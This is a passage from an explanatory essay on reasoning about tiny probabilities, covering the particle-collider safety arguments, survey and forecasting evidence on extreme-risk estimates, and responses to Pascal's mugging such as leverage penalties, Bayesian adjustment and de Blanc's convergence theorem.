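Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure.

In 2005, when the American collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the reasoning of its safety case, rather than the arithmetic. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because even in a universe where most planets are destroyed, every observer would be on one that had survived. They repaired the argument by using the date at which the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed rather late. With that correction, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per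 year.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) produced a more robust argument for the new machine, in three layers. First, several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then also have made charged black holes, which the Earth would have captured long ago. Third, even if black holes were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to destroy the Earth than the Earth has left, or they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever".

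Ord and colleagues admired this work but did not think it settled the matter. The end of the world would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the physics, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case is as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%, or about 1 in 650. They said people have very little idea what the chance of disaster given a flaw is, and that putting it so low without a substantive argument would be overly bold. They wanted further analysis, and not only by physicists, before anyone relied on the report.

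### Does a flawed argument make disaster likely?

The natural reply is that a mistake in a safety report does not make the machine dangerous. If an engineer makes an arithmetic mistake when checking a footbridge, the bridge will almost certainly stand. Her report is worthless as evidence, which leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe before reading it, probably that the bridge was safe.

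So P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, should be close to the chance that a well-informed person would have given before anyone wrote the report. For the collider, that need not be as high as 1 in 650. Even if all three layers of the safety argument failed, the machine would have to make black holes, and under standard physics it cannot. It could do so only if space had extra dimensions of a particular kind that nobody has detected. Someone who gave that a 1 in 1,000 chance, and accepted the 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, would put the chance of a black-hole disaster at no more than 1 in 10 million. The expected loss would then be at most 650 lives, which is within the illustrative limit even before counting the other things that would have to go wrong.

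The history of the American collider also gives the reply some support. The flaw was real and important, but when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, they got a smaller figure than the original. Castle Bravo counts against the reply, because the physics that the experts overlooked made the bomb more powerful. Whether a flaw matters depends on whether what the experts overlooked also causes the harm.

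Ord and colleagues could accept all of this. They asked for a substantive argument, and the point about extra dimensions is one, though it can be flawed too. Their formula therefore doesn't set a minimum probability for every disaster, but a sceptic who wants a figure well below the chance that her main argument is wrong needs a second reason that would hold even if that argument were wrong.

The best way to get such a reason is to find another argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million, provided that they are independent, which is hard to ensure. If three colleagues had repeated Kelvin's calculation with different thermometers, they would all have been wrong too, because none of them knew about radioactivity. *Probing the Improbable* recommends having other people redo the work with different theories and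 models, and setting up a rival team to try to show that the danger is real. It also suggests checking whether the same model correctly predicts the frequency of smaller, more common accidents.

*Probing the Improbable* addresses the objection that its method would prohibit everything, including dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has proposed a way in which it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Whether opposite possibilities really balance out like this is a large question of its own. A more awkward objection is that the paper may itself contain a mistake. In reply, it supposes a 90% chance that it is mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The report's estimate of one in a billion then gets a weight of 90% and the corrected estimate of one in a million a weight of 10%, which comes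 to about one in 10 million. On these numbers, even a reader who thinks the paper is probably wrong should multiply the report's figure by about a hundred.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but that Mangano, one of the collider's defenders, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That figure may be fair if the physics is right, but it is very hard to defend as a credence. It would require, for example, a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the argument is flawed and another 10⁻²⁰ chance that the flaw is fatal. The article says that such a number "lacks robustness", because the chance that it is wrong is so much higher than the chance of disaster it describes. The sensible correction is to something like one in a billion or one in a trillion, and at those odds the collider would still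 have been worth switching on.

### Forty heads in a row

Other writers think people have become too reluctant to give very small probabilities. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay by Brian Chau in From the New World, criticises the habit of treating 1% or 5% as the lowest respectable answer. Chau had in mind people who distrust every particular story of how artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity but still give the outcome a few percent, though his argument applies more generally. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Nobody thinks it arrogant to say so. He argues that large systems, even very complicated ones, often behave like this. In a large random network, for example, the chance that some route visits every point exactly once is close to zero when connections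 are sparse and close to one when they are dense, with only a narrow range in between.

Coin tosses are a good test of the model-error formula, because it applies to them too. Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads. If someone picks a coin at random and tosses it 20 times, the chance of 20 heads is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the textbook figure for a fair coin. With 40 tosses, the textbook figure is too low by a factor of about a hundred million. But if she tosses 40 *different* coins once each, the chance of 40 heads is less than half a percent higher than the textbook figure, because a two-headed coin guarantees only its own toss.

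So Chau is right that extreme probabilities can be reasonable. A tiny probability is justified when many separate things would all have to go wrong and no single mistake could make them go wrong together. It isn't justified if one hidden fact, such as a second head on the coin, would produce the whole result. Chau's historical case against an AI catastrophe is that past scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before anything comparable happened. That record contains at best a few dozen cases, and they have a lot in common, so it can't support a probability like one in a trillion the way forty separate coins can.

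Chau reports an answer from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. However large the system is, the thinking about it is done by a single person, whose reasoning can easily go wrong. Nanda is "a pretty firm atheist", for example, but would not put the chance of changing his mind after long deliberation as low as 10⁻²⁰. *Probing the Improbable* makes the same point about published reports.

Chau has two rebuttals. First, he argues that historical patterns and mathematical models rest on evidence, so critics should offer contrary evidence or identify a definite flaw in the method. He thinks nobody has done either. Second, he argues that Nanda's argument suits questions about machine learning less well than metaphysical questions, such as the existence of God, where evidence is hard to get.

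The first rebuttal is too demanding. Before 2005 nobody could have named the flaw in the American collider's safety case, but it would still have been a mistake to be certain there was none. Chau does have a point against anyone who goes straight from "I may be wrong" to "therefore at least 1%". Nanda's fallibility is a reason not to say 10⁻²⁰, but, like Pascal's, it sets no lower limit on the chance of any particular catastrophe.

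One reader who replied to Chau was reluctant to give a probability of zero to any of several ways AI might cause a disaster, and the probabilities added up to a low but not negligible total. He wondered whether he had a good argument for each scenario or just disliked saying zero. If he just disliked saying zero, the total depends on how many scenarios he can think of. Ten at a token 0.1% each come to 1%, and a hundred come to about 10%.

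### What people mean by "fifty-fifty"

The estimates so far have come from people who gave arguments for them. Most of the figures quoted in public debate are survey answers, and psychologists have studied what such answers mean.

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and a surprising number said 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies of this excess of 50% answers in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*. It appeared when people could write down any number, but vanished when they had a scale with the possible answers printed on it. They concluded that some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. With a large sample of adolescents and adults, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found that the answers also depend on whether the question is about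 a percentage of the population or a single person.

A few such answers can badly distort an average. Suppose nine people in ten put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth says 50% because she doesn't know. The average is about 5%, almost all of it due to her answer, while the median, or middle answer, is still 1 in 10,000. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) worked on how to redistribute the excess 50s after the data had been collected. A simpler precaution is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether the number was a good estimate or whether they did not know.

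Experts can make a more sophisticated version of this mistake. Having "very little idea" how likely disaster is if a safety argument fails does not make disaster likely. An expert who therefore puts the probability at a half, or even a tenth, has chosen a large number without the information to support it.

### The same question with different options

People who know little about a question tend to divide the probability equally among the possibilities it brings to mind. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) showed that a small change of wording can change which possibilities those are. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest or that it won't,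 while the second brings to mind seven. In their first study, which had 94 participants, 49% of those who got the second kind of wording gave the answer that equal shares would imply, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of the others.

The effect persisted even when people knew something about the subject. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people judged how likely the candidate was to get the job, and their median answer was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other. Fox and Clemen (2005), among others, took up this work, and follow-up studies examined how the effect varies with expertise and confidence.

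The original samples were small, so a recent replication is useful. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They found the effect again in most of the judgement tasks, including the recommendation letter, but it was weaker. They found no consistent effect for one of the original questions or in the study where people chose whether to take a bet. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful but say the effect depends more on context than they had expected.

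Giving a range instead of a single probability does not avoid the problem. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave lower and upper probabilities, and the way the question divided the possibilities still affected their answers. A sceptic who says "somewhere between one in a million and 1%" may have taken her upper figure from the wording of the question.

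None of these experiments involved probabilities anywhere near one in a million. But they suggest a reason to be suspicious of the question "Will this destroy humanity or not?", which offers only two possibilities. The same people would probably give extinction a lower probability if it were one of twenty things on a list of what might happen to humanity this century.

### Extinction at 5% and at one in 15 million

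In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on the risks of global catastrophe. Williams reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) took part, and that the institute put some of the same questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States.

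The 912 graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It also showed them ten examples for comparison, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. This time the median was 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

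The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000. The precaution described earlier is worth its burden only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8 million. If the probability is 5%, removing a tiny part of the danger would justify the precaution many times over, but if it is 1 in 15 million, removing all of the danger would not be enough. The same group of people would therefore have supported or opposed the precaution depending on which form they filled in.

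The survey does not show that the public really believes the lower figure, because it changed both the answer format and the examples. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, but a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may equally draw them towards odds of one in millions. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers proposed separating the two effects by giving the same rare examples as percentages, or by asking for odds with only ordinary examples. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it had probably mattered less for the experts, who had mostly thought about these questions before, and for the superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Another reader pointed out that an effect smaller than a factor of several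 hundred thousand could still be very large.

The professionals disagreed widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, excludes answers of exactly zero and compares a forecast near the top of the range (the 95th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 5th). Across four sets of forecasts, the higher figure was between about 5,800 and 489,000 times the lower one. Between 3% and 6% of the forecasts were exactly zero, contrary to Cromwell's rule, and most of those came from superforecasters.

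### Can anyone be good at tiny probabilities?

A superforecaster's reputation does not do much to justify a very small probability. The tournaments of 2011 to 2015 that established that reputation asked about events within the next year or so, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Someone who is excellent at telling 30% from 40% may still be very bad at telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

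Events will not soon show who is good at estimating such small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that most of the existential-risk forecasts for 2030 were very low, and the institute will track several of the important ones when they fall due. But if humanity survives to 2030, a forecaster who said 0.1% and one who said 0.0001% will both look right. It would take about 3,000 separate questions of that kind, all resolved without a catastrophe, to cast serious doubt on the higher figure.

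In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) describes the difficulty as a kind of observer effect. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much bigger than it is. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters could judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they could do so accurately in simulated worlds where the experimenters know the true answer. It was also trying out comparisons, in which a person says only whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, the risk of being struck by lightning.

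Some supporters of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one, which is a thousand times larger. A reader called Stan Pinsent replied to Morris that people rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they probably say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% much more often than the reverse. If he is right, and he admits he may not be, rounding up would add to people's existing tendency to overestimate these risks.

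Others would abandon numerical estimates altogether. In 2022 Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and his colleagues called the research on superforecasting a "masquerade". *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply, questions whether they can justify extreme caution without tacitly judging how likely rare events are. It is hard to see how they could. Someone who would ban a new accelerator but leave hospital X-ray machines running has already judged that the accelerator is more likely to destroy the world, and others can ask how much more likely and why.

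## Does a bigger claim deserve a smaller probability?

People who disagreed about the collider could argue about evidence from cosmic rays, but Pascal has only a stranger's word, and the stranger can raise the stakes just by naming a bigger number. The stranger would gain nothing by doing so if Pascal's credence in the claim fell at least as fast as the number rose. Several writers have tried to show that it should, but it is hard to find a reason that doesn't depend on wanting Pascal to keep his wallet.

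### What a stranger's word is worth

A person's word is evidence like any other. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, here how much likelier she is to say this if it is true than if it is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 dam in 10,000 is about to fail, and an engineer gives a warning for 95% of the failing dams and 1% of the sound ones. A warning is then 95 times as likely for a failing dam as for a sound one, so it raises the probability of failure from 1 in 10,000 to almost 1%. If her firm also sells repairs and she gives the same warning for 60% of the sound dams, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and her warning raises the probability to only about 1 in 6,300.

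The mugger is in a worse position than the engineer with repairs to sell. Suppose 1 stranger in 10,000 is a swindler who would tell this story, and Pascal's credence that any given stranger is a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension is 10⁻²⁰. When a stranger tells the story, Pascal can rule out everyone except swindlers and Operators, and the swindlers are 10¹⁶ times as likely. His credence that the stranger is an Operator rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, which happens to be the figure he gives in Bostrom's dialogue. But the mugger can't raise it further by swearing an oath or describing the Seventh Dimension in detail. A swindler would do the same, so the likelihood ratio of anything the mugger adds is about 1.

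This calculation assumes that a real Operator would certainly ask for the wallet. If, as Hiller and Hasan argue, he would be unlikely to bother asking, the story may not raise Pascal's credence at all. It fails to raise it only if an Operator is no more likely than a random stranger to try this, which on these numbers means at most once in 10,000 encounters. If he would do it once in a million, hearing the story should lower Pascal's credence from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²².

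The argument so far hasn't depended on the size of the promise. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argued that size must matter, because a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can't apply to every promise the mugger might make. If he promised a card trick, the probability that he would deliver would be more like 0.8. The reply was that card tricks don't need magic. Among promises that do need magic, the bigger ones don't obviously need a rarer kind. Pascal therefore has to explain why his prior should fall as the promise grows, and how fast.

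### How fast the probability has to fall

Let N be the number of lives that a stranger claims to be able to save. The expected number saved is N times the probability that he is telling the truth, and it depends heavily on how that probability shrinks:

| Lives claimed (N) | Expected lives if the probability is 1/√N | if it is 1/N | if it is 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | one millionth |
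| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 | one trillionth |

If the probability falls more slowly than 1/N, the mugger still wins by naming a big enough number. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the claim, as in the 1/N column, to limit how much a mugger can extract.

Occam's razor partly justifies giving bigger claims smaller probabilities. In its formal version, each extra binary digit (bit) needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers a stranger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A full description of the stranger's home universe and state of mind could easily need more bits than that, which would make the offer worthless. He sees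 no great puzzle in Bostrom's version for the same reason, as he would readily put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸.

The problem arises with numbers as large as a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. For a story to be improbable enough to offset that many lives, it would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a googolplex, like 3^^^^3, can be described in very few bits.

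### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason why the probability should fall. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, almost none of them can be the one who decides. Someone who knows only that she lives in such a world should therefore put her chance of being that person at about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The expected stakes are then N × 1/N, or about one life, whatever number the mugger names.

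Hanson's reasoning is better motivated than Pascal's improvised formula. It also applies to promises of happy days, because if a vast number of Pascal's future days depend on what he does this evening, this evening is very unusual among the evenings of his life.

But the penalty applies to a person's influence, not to the size of a disaster. As the population grows, any particular person's five dollars becomes less likely to determine whether an asteroid hits the Earth, but the impact doesn't become less likely. A sceptic can use the penalty against a claim about the difference a person would make, but not to lower the probability of the catastrophe.

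Ordinary evidence can also overcome the penalty when the numbers are ordinary. The captain of a submarine that carries nuclear missiles may control the fate of 100 million people. If he knew nothing about himself, he should put the chance that he was in such a position at 1 in 100 million. Twenty-seven independent observations, each twice as likely if he is a captain as if he isn't, would bring him to better than even odds, and one look around the control room gives him far more evidence than that. Yudkowsky makes a similar calculation for humanity, assuming that the people of Earth decide the fate of about 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. The prior comes to about 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence would overcome, provided that people can trust what they see.

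If a googolplex lives were at stake, no evidence would ever be enough. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a man who turns down the mugger's usual offer because he gives it a probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream. The man still refuses, because he would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. No experience could be that strong, since the chance that his neurons had rearranged themselves to fake it would always be greater than one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. He rejects them too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today influence over too many lives.

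Yudkowsky then noticed that the man would not behave as foolishly as this suggests. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The man's credence rises from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplied by N lives, that is an expected billion lives, so he should hand over the five dollars while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. The offer's expected value now depends only on the strength of the evidence, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger N. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. It is an odd state of mind, but the man ignores the mugger's claim until he sees strong evidence for it, which is roughly what one would want.

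A penalty of exactly 1/N is also flawed because it leaves every offer worth one expected life, so a mugger who asks for a penny to save N/500 people is still offering a bargain. Infinitely many such possibilities also exist, for N lives, N + 1 lives and so on, and if each contributes one expected life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the Occam penalty for complexity.

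The mugger's strongest argument is to ask Pascal to imagine seeing the sky torn open. Suppose Pascal admits that he would then think the story as likely as not, and that this evidence would have a likelihood ratio of, say, 10³⁰. His present credence must then be about 10⁻³⁰. With a googolplex of lives at stake, that is easily enough to justify handing over his wallet. So Pascal must either say that no miracle could persuade him or accept a credence at which he should pay.

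Yudkowsky responds by admitting that he is being inconsistent. If he saw strong evidence for something to which he had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he would conclude that the number had been too low and listen to the mugger, rather than mechanically multiply the probability by the strength of the evidence. But he would have to see the evidence, not just imagine it. Sensible people do behave like this, and the inconsistency is partly excusable in a person who can't work out all the consequences of her beliefs. But this describes good sense without providing a rule, and Yudkowsky himself called his overall proposal weak and the problem wide open.

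### A rough estimate and a sober prior

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar conclusion without any theory about a person's place in the universe. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he illustrates his method with beer reviews. Before averaging a beer's ratings, the website BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Three enthusiastic reviews are weak evidence, so they don't move the score far from the site's average.

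Karnofsky wants people to treat claims about how much good an action would do in the same way. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action is typically around m, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of s. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth e, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of t. If both the prior and the error follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the best estimate after combining them is an average in which each figure counts in proportion to its precision:

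adjusted value = (m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Take m = 0 and s = 1, so that one unit is the size of an ordinary action's effect. A stranger says that paying him would be worth 1,000 units, but on so little basis that the true value could easily be 0 or 2,000. The error then has a spread of about 1,000, and the sum is

(0/1 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1/1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.001

If a claim and its error are both of size X, the formula simplifies to X/(X² + 1), so the stranger's offer loses value as his promise grows beyond 1. A claim of 1 gives 0.5, a claim of 10 gives about 0.1, and a claim of a million gives about one millionth.

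Karnofsky contrasts this with the common argument that wild estimates justify action because, even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be completely wrong, one ten-thousandth of an enormous number is still a lot. This discount is less cautious than it sounds, because a claim of a million units still has an expected value of 100, and the expected value keeps rising with the size of the claim.

The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the error is as large as the claim. If careful measurement had reduced the error to 1 unit, the formula would give 500 for the claim of 1,000. That seems right, since the formula is supposed to give more weight to better evidence.

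The shape of the prior is more doubtful. On a bell curve, a value 1,000 standard deviations from the middle has a probability below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This prior therefore all but rules out an action doing a thousand times as much good as an ordinary one, even before anyone claims to have found one. Yet Edward Jenner's work on smallpox vaccination surely did far more good than that.

Suppose instead that 999 actions in 1,000 follow the narrow curve, and the remaining one comes from a curve with a spread of 1,000. The same rough estimate of 1,000 now gives an adjusted value of about 0.45, roughly 450 times more than before. The Cauchy distribution also has a hump in the middle, but its tails are much fatter, so extreme values are much more common. The chance of exceeding x falls only in proportion to 1/x. With a Cauchy prior of scale 1, the estimate of 1,000 and an equally rough estimate of a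 million both give an adjusted value of about 0.95. With even fatter tails, a bigger claim gets a higher adjusted value.

Some dangers do have fat tails. With each step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer but release about 32 times as much energy, so a few large ones account for most of the energy released. Someone who estimated the danger by fitting a bell curve to small tremors would miss most of it.

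Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, raised this objection in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. He agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale of multiples) suits either the mugger or the catastrophes he had written about. Karnofsky replied that such curves were more reasonable than Ord thought and that most of his argument did not depend on them. Karnofsky is right that any sensible prior should make people discount a rough estimate, but his result that a bigger claim counts for *less* does depend on the curves' thin tails.

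Karnofsky did not expect people to run the formula on real charities, since they would have to put numbers on both the prior and the error. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics, wrote that he had meant only to show that naive estimates mislead. The formula also cannot dismiss a whole class of causes. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply on LessWrong, makes that point, and Karnofsky agreed. He was criticising charities that rely on the size of the stakes and give no strong argument that they can make a difference.

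### Pascal's formula and the mugger's friends

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal has refused to name odds before he hears the promise. The mugger asks him instead for a formula that gives the odds for every possible promise. Pascal thinks the chance of getting even one day of bliss is about one in a billion, so for a promise of x days he offers

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Multiplying this by x always gives less than one millionth of a day, however large x is. He thinks that his wallet is safe.

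The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ others just like him will silently promise the same. Pascal finds this absurd and puts the chance that it is true at one in 1,000 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁸, but that isn't low enough. If the mugger promises 100 days, 2¹⁰⁰ others do too, and the expected gain is over 100,000 days even after Pascal multiplies by 10⁻¹⁸. His formula lowers the probability as the number of days in each promise grows, but not as the number of people making promises grows.

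Pascal responds with a new formula in which 2ˣ replaces x:

1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000))

He averages over everything the mugger might promise, giving longer promises rapidly shrinking odds, and gets a tiny number. But suppose the mugger makes one of the long promises, of x days from each friend. The number of friends cancels out in the new formula, leaving about x/10⁶ expected days if the friends are real. Pascal now puts the chance of that at 10⁻¹⁶, so a promise of 10²⁴ days from each friend is still worth 100 expected days, and he should pay.

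Pascal could have avoided this by applying his first formula to the total number of days on offer, whoever was offering them. The mugger would still object that Pascal keeps choosing formulas because they let him keep his money. Pascal admits that, apart from his wish to avoid paying, he has no clear idea what the right formula looks like. Hiller and Hasan take the charge that his choices are ad hoc seriously enough to look for a different solution, based on the possibility that other muggers might reward Pascal for refusing.

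The charge is strong because a probability is supposed to measure how likely the mugger is to deliver, and Pascal's reluctance to pay is no evidence about that. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the other side. Its author considers it obvious that refusing to pay a mugger is not irrational, and thinks that penalising large claims in the prior is the most promising way to justify refusing. The author admits that some long-shot gambles would still be worth taking under such a penalty.

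It is reasonable to reject an argument because its conclusion is obviously wrong. If a proof concludes that 1 equals 2, the sensible reaction is to look for the mistake. But the absurdity of the mugger's conclusion shows only that some step in the argument is wrong. It doesn't show that the mistake is in the probability, and it doesn't determine how fast the probability should fall as claims grow in less ridiculous cases.

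### Sums that never settle

Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that giving every hypothesis a prior based on its simplicity does not make expected utilities converge if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. In that case, a sceptic can't rely on such priors alone to do without special penalties for bigger claims.

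De Blanc imagined an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results. These probabilities may shrink very quickly, as long as a computer program could calculate a positive lower bound for each. The agent's utility depends on the numbers it gets back, and its size grows without limit, at least as fast as some unbounded computable function. De Blanc showed that the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is undefined.

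The proof depends on how large a number a short program can produce. If all programs are listed in order, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the input in question. No computable function can stay above B forever. If a computable function F did, someone could write a program that finds its own place in the list, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), because program p is one of the first p programs, and this contradicts the assumption.

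Under some hypotheses, the payoff grows as fast as B. A computer can calculate a lower bound on the probabilities of these hypotheses, so the probabilities can't keep shrinking as fast as B grows. For infinitely many of them, the payoff is bigger than one divided by the probability, so the product of the two is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge. It grows without limit if the terms are all gains, and if gains and losses alternate, it keeps fluctuating and has no value.

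In this argument, the agent cannot compare any two untried actions by expected utility, even if nobody has promised or threatened anything. Pascal therefore had this difficulty before he met the mugger.

The theorem doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's combined penalty, because that penalty depends on the payoff as well as the length of the description. It divides a hypothesis's simplicity weight by N, the number of lives at stake. Multiplying by N to calculate the expected value then leaves only the simplicity weight, and those weights add up to no more than 1 across all hypotheses. In a follow-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses or choosing a utility function that no computer could calculate. He suggests that the simplest may be to bound utility.

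The theorem rules out the idea that an ordinary Occam-style preference for simpler hypotheses will automatically shrink the probability of huge claims fast enough to offset their stakes. Anyone who wants that result has to add it as an assumption and defend it. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone's decision about a dam or a collider is meaningless, because no actual person adds up every computable hypothesis.

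### Long odds and poor evidence

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, focused more on the quality of the evidence than on astronomical numbers. In an essay that the blog post *Probability* (2013) reproduces, he warns against "Pascal's scams", movements or belief systems that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He argues that low probabilities in real life usually come from poor evidence and almost never from a lottery with known odds, and he traces the problems with such beliefs to this poor evidence. This is his answer to naive expected-value reasoning, by which a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion dollars is worth nearly a million dollars of effort.

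When the evidence is poor, people can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance, and in Szabo's example that is the difference between a million dollars of effort and one dollar. They are often just as unsure about the consequences, so a plan to prevent a disaster may make it worse. And if believers can't name a test that might count against their claim, waiting won't improve the evidence.

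Commenters on LessWrong objected in *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a discussion of the essay. One pointed out that people confidently dismiss a perpetual motion machine because they know laws of physics that forbid it. They have no such knowledge about an unexplored question, so their ignorance does not show that the danger is improbable. Another would call an argument Pascalian only when a person's own view of the world puts the chance at zero and she raises it slightly because she might be mistaken.

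When evidence is poor, the risk can be higher than the middle guess. Suppose a scientist's middle guess for some catastrophe is 1 in a million, but she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The probability she assigns should be the average of those two, about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times her middle guess. The average depends almost entirely on the higher figure.

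This works only if she considers the two figures equally likely. If her credence of one in a million already takes all her uncertainty into account, she must think there is only about 1 chance in 1,000 that the higher figure is correct. That credence already reflects the poor evidence, so her opponent can't cite the poor evidence to raise it, nor can Szabo's followers cite it to lower it.

Poor evidence is a reason to look for better evidence before taking a burdensome precaution. Suppose a precaution has a burden equivalent to 1,000 lives and would remove all danger of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. At a credence of one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 lives and is worth its burden. But suppose a quick study could settle whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or one in a billion. A credence of one in a million then implies a 99.9% chance that the study will find the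 lower figure, at which the precaution would save an expected 8 lives and not be worth its burden. Waiting for the study keeps nearly all the expected benefit and reduces the expected burden from 1,000 lives to about one, so the study would be worth doing even if its own burden were equivalent to 900 lives.

Investigating first is not an option if the danger could arrive before the results, or if no study could tell the two probability estimates apart. The mugger demands the wallet tonight, which leaves Pascal no time to investigate, but a swindler would set the same deadline.

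## Do opposite possibilities cancel the threat?

The mugger wants Pascal to think about what might happen if he pays, but Pascal could also ask what might happen if he refuses. If he is as likely to get his happy days by refusing as by paying, then paying doesn't improve his odds, and premise 4, that acting improves the odds, is false. The only remaining difference between the two choices is the 10 livres he would lose by paying.

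### An imam could argue the same way

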